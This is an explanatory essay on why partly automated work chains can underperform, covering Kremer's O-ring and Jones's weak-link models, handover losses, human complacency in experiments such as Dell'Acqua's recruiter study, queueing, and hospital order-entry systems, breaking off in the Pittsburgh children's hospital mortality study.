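# When partly automated systems perform worse than people or machines alone

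## Chains of tasks, weak links, and what counts as doing worse

In partial automation, machines do some steps of a job and people do the rest. Most automation takes this form, at least for a time. Car plants used robots for spot-welding and painting but kept people for much of the final assembly, and offices that bought spreadsheets still employed accountants. Economists study partial automation with models in which a product requires many tasks, while engineers and psychologists focus more on handoffs between people and machines. Both groups have found cases where a capable machine improved the overall result less than expected from its own performance, and some where the service as a whole got worse.

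A hospital drug order is an example of a chain, a sequence of steps that must all happen to deliver one product or service. A doctor chooses a drug and dose and writes the order. A pharmacist checks it against the patient's allergies and other medicines and sends the drug to the ward. A nurse confirms who the patient is and gives the drug. If the nurse gives it to the wrong patient, the doctor's sound judgement and the pharmacist's careful check do not help the patient who needed the drug.

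Now suppose the hospital automates the writing and carrying of the order. The doctor picks the drug from a menu on a screen, and the order reaches the pharmacy at once. This improves that step because nobody has to decipher handwriting any more, though a doctor can now click on the line above the right one. It also affects the steps downstream, meaning later in the chain. A pharmacy that used to receive orders in a trickle may get a whole ward round's worth in ten minutes, and if it has no more staff than before, the orders wait there. The pharmacy has become the bottleneck, the step with the least capacity. A less obvious loss is that the pharmacist no longer has to phone the doctor about illegible orders, and during those calls the pharmacist might have queried the dose as well.

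The hospital now runs a mixed chain, in which machines do some steps and people do the others. The alternatives are an all-human chain and an all-machine chain that deliver the same service. Comparing the three requires a model of how the quality of the whole depends on the quality of each step, and economists have two that are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its booster rockets relied on O-rings, ring-shaped rubber seals that close the gap between two parts, and the cold on launch day made them brittle. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one destroyed it. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) uses the accident to illustrate production in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. He describes a firm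 whose product needs n tasks and gives each task a quality q, the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker performs the task.

That definition is looser than it looks. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five. It can equally describe one who always takes 5 percent off the value, or one who makes a 10 percent mistake half the time. Expected output is then

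y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, α is a number for how much capital adds, and B is what each worker would produce, with one unit of capital, if nobody made mistakes. For chains of steps the part that matters is the product in the middle. The qualities multiply.

If a chain has ten steps, each done at a quality of 0.98, few managers would worry about any one of them. But the qualities multiply, so the whole chain reaches only 0.82 and loses almost a fifth of its value. Replacing one of the ten workers with a flawless machine raises the figure only to 0.83, while replacing nine raises it to 0.98. If one worker is instead replaced with a machine that manages only 0.80, the figure falls to 0.67.

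Kremer adds two assumptions on which much of the model depends. The first is that mistakes at different steps are independent, so a careless doctor does not make the pharmacist any more or less careful. The second is that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. Hospitals partly get around the second assumption, for instance by having another nurse check a dangerous dose, but the model can represent this redundancy only as a higher q for the step.

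Because the qualities of the steps are multiplied together, the value of improving one step also depends on the quality of the others. In the chain of ten, raising one step's quality by 0.01 adds about 0.008 to the whole if the other nine are at 0.98, and the full 0.01 if they are perfect. Kremer concludes that firms with excellent workers in every task but one will bid the most for an excellent worker in the last, so good workers end up working together. He used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and why small differences in skill could produce huge differences in income between countries. He was not writing about machines, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The better the machines in a chain become, the more a poor performer in the remaining steps, human or otherwise, reduces the quality of the whole.

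The order of steps also matters in a variant of the model where they happen one after another and workers can spot a spoiled item and stop. A late mistake wastes all the earlier work, so the most reliable workers belong at the end. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where an assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and the master did the face and hands. A hospital that followed this logic would guard the bedside step most closely. But the logic fits drug orders imperfectly, because the danger there is a mistake that nobody spots.

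### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

Kremer's model deals with quality, but chains can also fail because a step lacks capacity. The economist Charles Jones built a model with an adjustable number for how far plenty at one step makes up for scarcity at another. Jones (2011) writes in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that any one of several problems can doom a project in a poor country. For example, instructions for making socks are of little use to a firm that cannot import knitting machines, buy spare parts or rely on the electricity. The scarcest input is the weak link, the step whose low quality or capacity holds back the output of the whole chain.

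The adjustable number is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, it does so poorly. With n steps of equal weight, each producing yᵢ, the output of the chain is

Y = [ (1/n) × Σ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. Jones points out that it is a type of average called the power mean, and that lowering σ gives more weight to the smallest values. When σ is very large, the function becomes the arithmetic mean. At σ = 0.5 it is the harmonic mean, and as σ approaches zero it becomes the minimum, so total output equals that of the worst step.

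Suppose a chain has five steps, four of which can handle 100 orders an hour and the fifth only 20. Their average capacity is 84 orders an hour. The chain's output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between steps, which measures how well faster steps can make up for slower ones. Output is 56 at σ = 0.5, 38 at σ = 0.3, and 20, the capacity of the slowest step, at σ = 0.

The same formula shows what happens when machines become extraordinarily good at part of the work. Start with all steps producing the same amount, y. Let a share s of them become infinitely productive, and leave the effort on the rest unchanged. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated steps simply drop out of the sum. What remains is (1−s) × y^((σ−1)/σ). Raising that to the outer exponent gives

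Y = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) × y

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1. If machines take over 80 percent of the steps and can do an unlimited amount of each, output rises by a factor of 1/0.2, or five. If σ were 1 or more, the same change would make output infinite.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that effort on the remaining steps is unchanged. If people can move from the automated steps to the remaining ones, each remaining step gets five times as much labour, and output rises 25-fold instead of fivefold. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study of how much automation has contributed to American growth, gives a general formula for this case. Whether people can move depends on the chain. A software team can move its programmers to testing, for example, but a hospital cannot move its doctors to dispensing.

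The fivefold figure also depends heavily on σ, and Jones has not kept to one value:

| σ | 2% of steps become infinitely productive | 50% | 80% | 80%, and people move to the other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 25 |

*Factor by which output rises, from the two formulas above.*

Jones (2026) makes his argument about artificial intelligence in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert, so a hundred-million-fold increase in the transistors on a desk has not made anyone a hundred million times more productive. In a talk of the same title, Jones gives the rule of thumb that infinite software would raise GDP by software's share of GDP, about 2 percent, which matches the formula at σ = 0.5. According to the blog Conversable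 Economist (2026), whose author is managing editor of the journal that published the essay, the essay includes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. That matches σ = 0.2; at 0.5, GDP would double. Slides by Jones and Tonetti from January 2026 used 0.5 as the baseline, their March paper used 0.3, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used 0.5 again. So the fivefold example is consistent with some of Jones's own work, but about three times as generous as the assumption behind the 19 percent.

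The difference affects how one reads his claims, such as the remark in his talk that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. The rise is 60 percent at σ = 0.2, which is modest for so large an improvement, but nearly sevenfold at σ = 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti support a value below 1 with a large literature on how easily capital replaces labour, which almost always finds an elasticity under 1. One survey of it finds a mean of 0.3, and recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as a ceiling on σ, because firms that can also change which tasks they automate have more room to substitute. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to information technology, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has multiplied enormously. An input that gets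 cheaper and more abundant while its share of income shrinks is behaving as a complement, something people want only in proportion to other things. Korinek and colleagues are more cautious, noting that estimates across tasks and occupations range from below 1 to above 1.

All of this describes whole economies. There are reasons to expect σ to be lower within a single chain, since each drug order needs one prescription, one dispensing and one dose at the bedside, and dispensing the drug twice doesn't help. One measurement for software work puts σ at about 0.25. But people do find ways around a weak step. Jones concedes that complementarity often has smaller effects than expected, because opportunities for substitution keep counteracting them.

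In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique of Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor argues that weak links limit the gains from automation only while some of them are still human. The blogger expects AI to become general enough to take over the rest sooner than Jones does. The disagreement is more about timing than mechanism, because in Jones and Tonetti's own simulations growth explodes once the last weak links are automated. For a single service, this implies that a chain with one human step left can perform very differently from a chain with none, even if the machines in both are the same.

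If the formula has five equal steps and σ = 0.5, making one step infinitely productive raises output by 25 percent, while stopping one reduces output to zero. Jones applies this asymmetry to AI, arguing that weak links slow the benefits and may speed up the risks, since someone who means harm has to damage only one link.

### Four comparisons

Statements that automation "made things worse" can mean several different things, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another. A small invented example keeps them apart. Suppose the drug order has the following step qualities, with Kremer's rule for combining them:

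| Step | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Pharmacy | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Bedside | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Whole chain | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The hospital automates only prescribing and gets 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 0.94. A manager who expected the whole service to match the machine's 0.99 will be disappointed, but this mixed chain is still the best of the three.

Suppose instead that the hospital automates prescribing and the bedside step but keeps its pharmacists. The result is 0.78, which is better than the all-machine chain but worse than the all-human chain. In another trade the all-machine chain might be the better of the two, and then the same finding, that a mixed chain does worse than the better pure chain, would be a reason for managers to remove the people.

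If the hospital automates the pharmacy and the bedside but leaves prescribing to doctors, it gets 0.73, which is worse than both the all-human and all-machine chains. This is a much stronger finding than either of the others, because it means that automating everything or automating nothing would be an improvement. It is also hard to establish, because it requires working versions of both the all-human and all-machine chains, and for most services the all-machine version does not exist.

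Most field studies compare a service after a change with the same service before it, because those are usually the only two things researchers can observe. A measured fall in quality, speed, safety or access after the change is service degradation, and it matters to the people who depend on the service whatever its cause. But the old service may differ from what an all-human chain could deliver now. Suppose the hospital cut its pharmacy staff in the same month that it installed the screens, and quality fell from 0.90 to 0.87. If the smaller staff working on paper would have managed only 0.85, the mixed chain is worse than the old service but better than people alone could now deliver. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the fall to the screens, although the staff cut caused it.

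The old service may also have already used machines, and its staff had years of practice with it, but staff measured soon after a site switches to the new system are still learning.

Each of these comparisons also needs a stated measure, because a mixed chain can be slower but safer, or cheaper but worse. Economic models tend to obscure the second case. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, a firm gives a task to machines when they do it at lower cost, but cost per dose is not what matters to a patient.

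Weak-link models by themselves predict only that a mixed chain will gain less than hoped. In both Kremer's formula and the CES formula, improving one step while holding the others fixed never lowers the chain's output. If a manager gives each step to whichever performer is better at it, every step is done at least as well as in the all-human or all-machine chain, so the mixed chain's output is at least as high as either's. The failures in the example above came from giving machines the steps that people did better.

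Besides good management, the proof assumes that automation leaves the list of steps unchanged. Jones and Tonetti hold the set of tasks fixed and remark that adding new ones could easily reduce output where tasks are complements. By Kremer's arithmetic, if a flawless machine replaces one of ten steps at 0.98, but someone must then copy its results into a second system, also at 0.98, the chain is back at its original 0.82.

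It also assumes that a step's quality does not depend on who does the step before it. The pharmacist in the table works at 0.98 after a human prescriber. If the pharmacist checks neatly typed orders more quickly and slips to 0.90, the chain with automated prescribing scores 0.86, below the 0.90 that people managed alone, even though the machine prescribes better than the doctor did. The dependence can also improve quality. In a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, when machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

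## How a mixed chain can fall below both people alone and machines alone

Kremer's rule for combining steps limits how badly a mixed chain can do. Take a chain of n steps in which people do every step at quality q and machines do every step at quality θ (theta). People alone score q^n and machines alone score θ^n. If machines take k of the steps and people keep the other n−k, the mixed chain scores

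θ^k × q^(n−k) = (θ^n)^(k/n) × (q^n)^((n−k)/n)

The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the two pure chains, an average that multiplies numbers where an ordinary average adds them. Like any average of two numbers, it lies between them, so the mixed chain never does worse than both pure chains, whatever k is.

With ten steps, q = 0.98 and θ = 0.97, people alone score 0.82 and machines alone 0.74. A mixed chain with five steps each scores 0.78, and it would have to lose another 5 percent of that to fall below the machines. This margin shrinks as machines and people become closer in quality, and when they are equally good, any loss from mixing puts the chain below both. So a mixed chain is most likely to be the worst of the three when the machines are about as good as the people. If the machines reached 0.999, the mixed chain would score 0.90 and could lose 9 percent before people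 alone did better, though machines alone would score 0.99.

The bound depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail in practice: each performer is equally good at every step, work passes between people and machines without loss, people do their remaining steps as well as before, and nothing has to wait.

### Steps in the wrong hands

In a mixed chain, steps can go to the worse performer, as happened at the hospital that automated its pharmacy and bedside steps. If people score 0.9 and 0.8 on two steps, machines score 0.8 and 0.9, and the scores multiply, people alone and machines alone each reach 0.72. A mixed chain reaches 0.81 if each step goes to the better performer and 0.64 if each goes to the worse.

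A manager who knew all four numbers would never choose 0.64, but managers seldom know them. They tend to automate the steps that they can buy a product for, or that cost the most in wages, and these may not be the steps that machines do better. An average over the whole job can also hide how machines and people compare at each step. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to all-human teams or teams that included an AI agent, which made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank. The teams with AI made 50 percent more ads per worker and wrote better text, while the all-human teams made better images. An ad needs both, and a manager who looked only at the number of ads and the quality of the text could easily automate the images as well.

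### Losses at the handover

Suppose the machines' five steps sit together in the middle of the chain of ten, so that work is handed over twice, from people to machines and back. If each handover keeps 98 percent of the value, the score falls from 0.78 to 0.75, still just above the 0.74 of machines alone. If the machine and human steps alternate instead, there are nine handovers and the score falls to 0.65, well below both pure chains, although people and machines do every step as well as before.

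All-human chains also lose information at handovers. For example, a doctor's handwriting loses information that a typed order keeps. Only losses beyond those that occur when people pass work to each other count against the mixed chain.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the size of the loss depends on where in a job the work is handed over. Handovers are easier at points such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, which a worker can describe briefly. Elsewhere, the person who receives the work has to reconstruct what the previous worker was thinking. Their example is a professor who wipes the board. A cheaper worker could do it, but finding one in the middle of a lecture and explaining what to wipe would cost more than it saved. When the work comes from an AI system, someone also has to review and adjust it each time, which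 adds to the loss, as Burnham explains in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*.

A handover between a machine and a person can lose value even when the machine does its step perfectly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, model a shop where one manager decides what to recommend to each customer and another decides what to stock. Without AI, the first manager always recommends the bestseller because it is the most likely match, and the second always stocks it. Suppose the bestseller suits half the customers, a right recommendation is worth 1, and having the recommended item in stock is worth 2. The shop then earns an average of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 per customer.

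Now the first manager gets an AI that always correctly predicts which item suits the customer, so every recommendation is right, which is worth 1. But the second manager can't see the predictions and still does best by stocking the bestseller, which now matches the recommendation only half the time. The shop earns 1 + 1 = 2, less than before. If the first manager could tell the second about each recommendation, or if one system made both decisions, the shop would earn 3.

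The people in this model care about the shop's total, so with these numbers the first manager would ignore the AI. The total falls if head office tells the manager to follow it. If a right recommendation were instead worth 2 and stock worth 1, following the AI would raise the total from 2 to 2.5. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that without communication AI suits modular organisations, in which one decision can still bring a benefit even if another goes wrong. Once people can communicate, AI brings larger gains to organisations whose decisions depend on each other, such as a clothing service that earns nothing from a parcel the customer sends back.

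### Worse human work on the remaining steps

If the people in the chain of ten slip from 0.98 to 0.96 on the five steps they keep, the mixed chain scores 0.70, below both pure chains. The two handovers, at 0.98 each, lower the score to 0.67.

In a 1983 paper on industrial plants, which Friedrichsen quotes at length in *AI and the ironies of automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why people might perform worse when they supervise machines. Operators who watch an automatic process lose the skills they no longer practise, and they recall facts about the process more slowly, because memory depends on use. They cannot watch for rare faults either, since even motivated people stop paying effective attention after about half an hour of watching something that rarely changes. An alarm can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making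 operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, which their successors will never acquire. Automation therefore leaves the operator with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone running the process by hand. The crew of Air France 447 faced a similar problem in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left them to fly the plane.

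Bainbridge reasoned from studies of attention and skill, and did not compare a mixed chain with people or machines alone. Later experiments have measured parts of the effect. Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin asked people to look for defects on circuit boards. According to Gizmodo, half of them believed that a robot called Panda had already inspected the boards, and could hear it working in another room. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, reported that this half missed more defects than the people who thought they were working alone, though both groups spent about as long on the task. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suspect that the participants looked at the boards without really processing what they saw. The experiment lasted a single session, and people's habits might change over months of working with the same robot.

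The result is weaker evidence against mixed chains than it looks, because an inspector who follows a robot is a second check, and a defect gets through only if both miss it. Suppose the robot and the person would each catch 80 percent of defects, and their misses are independent. Together they would catch 96 percent. If the person relaxes and catches only 70 percent, the pair still catches 94 percent, more than either alone. Relaxing can make the chain worse than both alone when only the person does a step, or when the person can overrule the machine.

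#### The recruiter experiment

In the best-known experiment on the subject, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters could overrule the AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that needs mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI advisers, and told those with an adviser how often it was right. Recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the other 32 counted. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

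| AI adviser | Recruiters followed its advice | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 |

*Figures from the regression estimates of Dell'Acqua.*

Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters with the better of two imperfect advisers did worse than those with the weaker one because they stopped paying attention. Recruiters with the weaker adviser did spend about ten seconds longer on each application, which fits that explanation. The accuracy figures support it less well, because the two groups differ by one percentage point, and chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. On a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were, the gap is larger and borderline statistically significant.

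Later accounts have made the result sound firmer. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls it clear and striking. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says recruiters with the better AI decided worse than recruiters with no AI, but they scored about two points higher. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Mollick's version and doubts that the gap between the two advisers would appear again in a second experiment. He also notes that the instructions not only gave different percentages but also described the company as "very pleased" with the better AI and "pleased" with the weaker one, so the wording might explain some of the difference in behaviour.

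The table does show that the recruiters held the two better advisers back. An adviser that was right 85 percent of the time would, working alone, have beaten every recruiter-and-adviser pair except those with the near-perfect adviser. Those pairs scored about 15 points lower than their adviser would have alone, because the recruiters overruled advice that was almost never wrong. All three kinds of pair scored higher than recruiters alone, so none fell below both people and machine. Pairs with the weakest adviser did about as well as the machine would have done by itself. Pairs with the 85 percent adviser scored between people and machine, much closer to the people, and pairs with the near-perfect adviser scored about halfway between.

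In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a recruiter working with an AI can do worse than a diligent person but never worse than the AI alone. The recruiter sees the AI's signal and then either trusts it or makes an effort that is certain to find the right answer. Recruiters make that effort less often as the signals improve, so accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI gets better. They overrule the AI only after finding the right answer, so overruling it never lowers accuracy. Real recruiters, however, overruled the AI and were wrong. For a pair to do worse than both the person alone and the machine alone, people would have to trust the machine where it fails and overrule it where it is right, often enough that each kind of mistake does more harm than the help does good.

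#### Slower work beside a robot

People can also slow down. In *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, Beer, Qi and Rios (2025) had two workers do tasks one after the other on a joint project that paid a bonus for finishing early. In some groups, a robot replaced either the upstream or the downstream worker. People took longer when working with a robot, although the researchers had expected them to work faster because a robot's timing is certain and a colleague's is not. Projects with a robot still finished more often and sooner than those with two people, because the robot's reliability outweighed the human delay. Automating the upstream step helped more than automating the downstream one.

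Beer and colleagues trace part of the slowdown to people who care about others' payoffs and work harder for a human partner. Knowledge at Wharton summarises a related model of teams by Pinar Yildirim and Mustafa Dogan, in which replacing some members with machines can raise a firm's costs because of how the remaining members react. In Beer and colleagues' experiment, however, the reaction only reduced the gain.

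### Queues

A chain has to deliver on time as well as produce good work. Suppose a reviewer can check 10 items a day and 8 arrive. If the items arrive at random, and the time each check takes varies just as randomly, the average item spends 1/(10 − 8) = half a day with the reviewer, waiting included. If machines upstream then raise arrivals to 9.5 a day, the reviewer can still keep up, but the average item spends 1/(10 − 9.5) = two days there, so a 19 percent increase in arrivals quadruples the delay.

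The formula comes from the simplest model in queueing theory. If every check took exactly a tenth of a day, the delay would still more than triple, from about 0.3 days to one day. Work piles up whenever a few items arrive close together, and a reviewer with little spare time takes a long while to clear it.

If machine-made items take 50 percent longer to check, the reviewer can handle only 6.7 a day. At the old flow of 8 a day, the queue keeps growing by 1.3 items every working day and reaches about 27 after four weeks. The chain delivers 6.7 items a day, compared with 8 for people alone.

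When a chain moves only as fast as its slowest step, assigning steps to the wrong performer can't by itself make a mixed chain slower than both people alone and machines alone. If each step keeps the speed it had in its pure chain, it runs at least as fast as that chain's slowest step. Suppose people write 8 items a day and check 10, while machines write 100 and check 50. Machine writing with human checking then yields 10 a day, against 8 for people alone. Output falls to 6.7 only if people take longer to check machine-written items, and a manager can't measure how much longer until the machines are already producing. Code review is the obvious modern case.

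Checks might take longer because a machine's mistakes are unfamiliar, or because the machine handles the easy cases and passes on the rest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that success on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose an office gets ten cases a day, of which six take half an hour and four take two hours, for a total of 11 hours. A machine that handles all six easy cases automates 60 percent of the cases but removes only 27 percent of the hours, so cutting the staff by 60 percent would soon create a backlog.

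The backlog clears if the people who used to write the items become reviewers, which doubles reviewing capacity to 13.3 items a day. Managers could also limit the machines' output. If the reviewer checks faster instead, the queue disappears but quality falls.

### More time for the steps that remain

In all these examples, people don't put the time that automation saves into the steps they keep. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study what happens when people do, a mechanism they call focus.

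*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Alex Imas's Substack, sets out the model step by step. A worker has h hours and n tasks, and the quality of a task is the number of hours it gets multiplied by a productivity a. Dividing the time equally gives each task a quality of ah/n, and the job's output is (ah/n)^n. If machines take k tasks at quality θ, each remaining task gets h/(n−k) hours and rises to quality ah/(n−k). Output is higher than before if

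θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The term ah/n is the worker's quality before automation. The term after it, which is always below 1, is the fraction of that quality the machine must reach to keep output from falling. In a job of ten tasks, this fraction is 0.39 if the machine takes one task, 0.50 if it takes five and 0.77 if it takes nine. So if the machine does five tasks half as well as the worker did, output stays the same because the worker does the other five twice as well.

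This version heavily favors automation because it lets quality grow in proportion to hours without limit. A pharmacist who already gets 98 orders in 100 right can't become twice as good. If quality stops at 1, extra time can at most make the five human steps in the chain of ten perfect. The chain then scores 0.97^5 = 0.86, which still beats both pure chains. But to match people alone, the machines would need a quality of at least 0.96, not the 0.49 that the formula gives. Focus should matter most in work that is far from its ceiling, such as research or design, and least where people are already careful and errors are rare.

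The result also depends on whether the employer cuts the worker's hours. If it cuts them in proportion to the tasks it automates, each remaining task gets the same time as before and the original bound applies again.

In the model, once machines have taken nine of ten tasks, the worker spends all their hours on the tenth and does it ten times as well as at the start. A machine must be that good to replace the worker without lowering output, so judged by output alone, a mixed chain should last a long time. The essay on Imas's Substack argues that firms will nevertheless invest most in automating the last step, because automating one task out of 20 still leaves a worker to pay, while automating the only remaining task removes the wage. If firms replace the worker before the machine is good enough, the service gets worse.

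Some field evidence suggests that people do better with fewer tasks. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job of scanning goods and taking payment and a job in which they only scanned. Scanning productivity rose by more than 10 percent when they only scanned. In the usual job, cashiers who scanned faster took longer over payments, which suggests that effort on one task left less for the other. The gain was in speed and is little evidence about accuracy. Beer and colleagues, by contrast, found that people worked more slowly beside robots, perhaps because their participants were waiting on a partner and the cashiers were not.

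### Why the first automated steps may bring little

The rule of giving each step to whoever does it better assumes that each step can be judged separately. Demirer and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a person must check any AI step that stands alone, and if the result is wrong, the AI repeats the step until it gets it right. But the AI can do several neighbouring steps in one run, and then the person checks only the final result. For example, an analyst might ask an AI system to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, then read only the report.

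Their example has three steps in a row, with times that could be in minutes:

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person does A and B and the AI does C, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three in one run, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 0.26, so the person has to check nearly four attempts on average. Each check takes the same four minutes as checking C alone, so the total is 15.6 minutes, less than half. The AI is therefore given step B, even though it fails at it seven times in ten, because having a person do B would split the run in two.

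The result depends on the final check being quick. If checking the whole run took more than about nine minutes, the step-by-step arrangement would be quicker, and if it meant checking A, B and C separately, the run would take over two hours. Demirer and colleagues also assume that the person catches every failure. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were not nearly that reliable, and an error from step B that the final check misses lowers quality, which a model of time does not measure.

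The order of steps also affects whether AI saves time. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, four steps alternate between ones that suit AI and ones that don't, and the fastest plan is to use no AI, which takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do them in one run and the total falls to 24 minutes. In data on actual AI use, they found that AI-performed steps occur in unbroken blocks more often than expected by chance, and that similar steps are more likely to be done by AI when their neighbours are. They had to use a language model to put the tasks of many occupations in order, but they also found the pattern in business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence.

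Gains then come unevenly as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues consider only steps B and C and let the quality of the AI rise from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for C only, and the time falls to 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, it combines the two steps in one run, and the time falls to 4 minutes when the AI is perfect. The last 8 percent of the improvement saves more time than the first 92 percent. The total time never rises, so a firm that chooses well does not lose by adopting AI early. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, told Burnham that the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains before the threshold, but this calculation leaves out those costs.

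Philip Trammell describes another mechanism that produces a similar pattern in *Workflows and Automation*. Doing one task makes people better at related ones, so handing over a few tasks in a cluster can make the worker less productive at the rest. In his example, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, and then an AI takes over the writing. If the programmer is half as productive at debugging code they didn't write, debugging now fills the whole day and the AI has saved no time.

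If the programmer is only a third as productive, the same work takes a day and a half. Programmers who could choose would go back to writing their own code, but those whose manager requires them to use the AI can't, and the mixed chain is slower than people alone. In Trammell's model, workers keep some tasks that machines could perform, which is why automating the first few adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest of the cluster brings a larger gain, because no one needs the lost practice anymore. Trammell expects an even larger gain if machines learn from each other's work, so that automating two jobs has more than twice the effect of automating one.

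### When the cheapest chain is a mixed one

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that firms should often stop at partial automation, rather than hurry through it or avoid it, because the last gains in accuracy cost the most. AI models improve predictably with more data, larger size and more computing, but each further improvement needs much more of them. Reaching good accuracy may be cheap, while going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more. Past some point, the extra accuracy costs more than the wages it saves, so the firm does better to let people handle the remaining cases.

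Researchers estimated the costs of automating computer vision tasks, using 420 tasks from 263 American occupations and a survey of 3,778 people who know the work about how accurate each task needs to be. For a single firm that builds its own system, about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks is worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When many firms share one system, the development cost per firm falls, far more tasks become worth automating, and firms that adopt usually leave only a small share of the task to people. Partial automation therefore makes the most sense for firms that pay for their own system's accuracy, and it makes less sense as general-purpose AI gets better and cheaper.

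Li and colleagues compare costs at a fixed level of required accuracy. They estimate how much human time an AI system saves from how much uncertainty it leaves for people to resolve. This is reasonable if people do the remaining work as quickly and as well as they did before. If machine-made items take 50 percent longer to check, or if reviewers lose the skill to check them, partial automation saves less than they estimate. Fully manual work and full automation both avoid these problems, so a firm that takes them into account will choose one of those two options more often.

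## Electronic health records in hospitals

An electronic health record holds a patient's history, test results, medicines and notes in a system that staff can open from any ward. Doctors use one part of it, computerized order entry, to order drugs, tests and appointments. This part, which was the change in the drug-order example above, replaces the paper form and the clerks who copied it out, but people still choose the treatment, check the order, draw the blood and give the drug.

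Studies compare this mix of human and automated work with paper records, an earlier computer system or other hospitals. None includes a fully automated group, because no hospital treats inpatients without doctors and nurses.

On average, computerized order entry makes drug orders safer. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 meta-analysis, pooled 16 hospital studies and found about half as many medication errors with order entry as with paper. Six of those studies also counted preventable harm from drugs, which fell by about half. Thirteen of the 16 compared a hospital before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time may explain some of the gain. The analysis also left out studies of children, whose doses must be worked out by weight.

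Effects on deaths are harder to find. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a 2024 review, covers 54 results. Deaths fell significantly in 23, rose significantly in two, and did not change significantly in the other 29. Reducing prescribing errors may not prevent many deaths, because pharmacists and nurses catch some errors and most of the others aren't fatal. The rare increases in deaths are more relevant to when partly automated systems fail, and the best known comes from a children's hospital.

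### Three children's hospitals

In 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to computerized order entry across the whole hospital in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied children transferred there for specialist care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After the researchers adjusted for other factors affecting survival, the odds of death were still more than three times as high after the switch.

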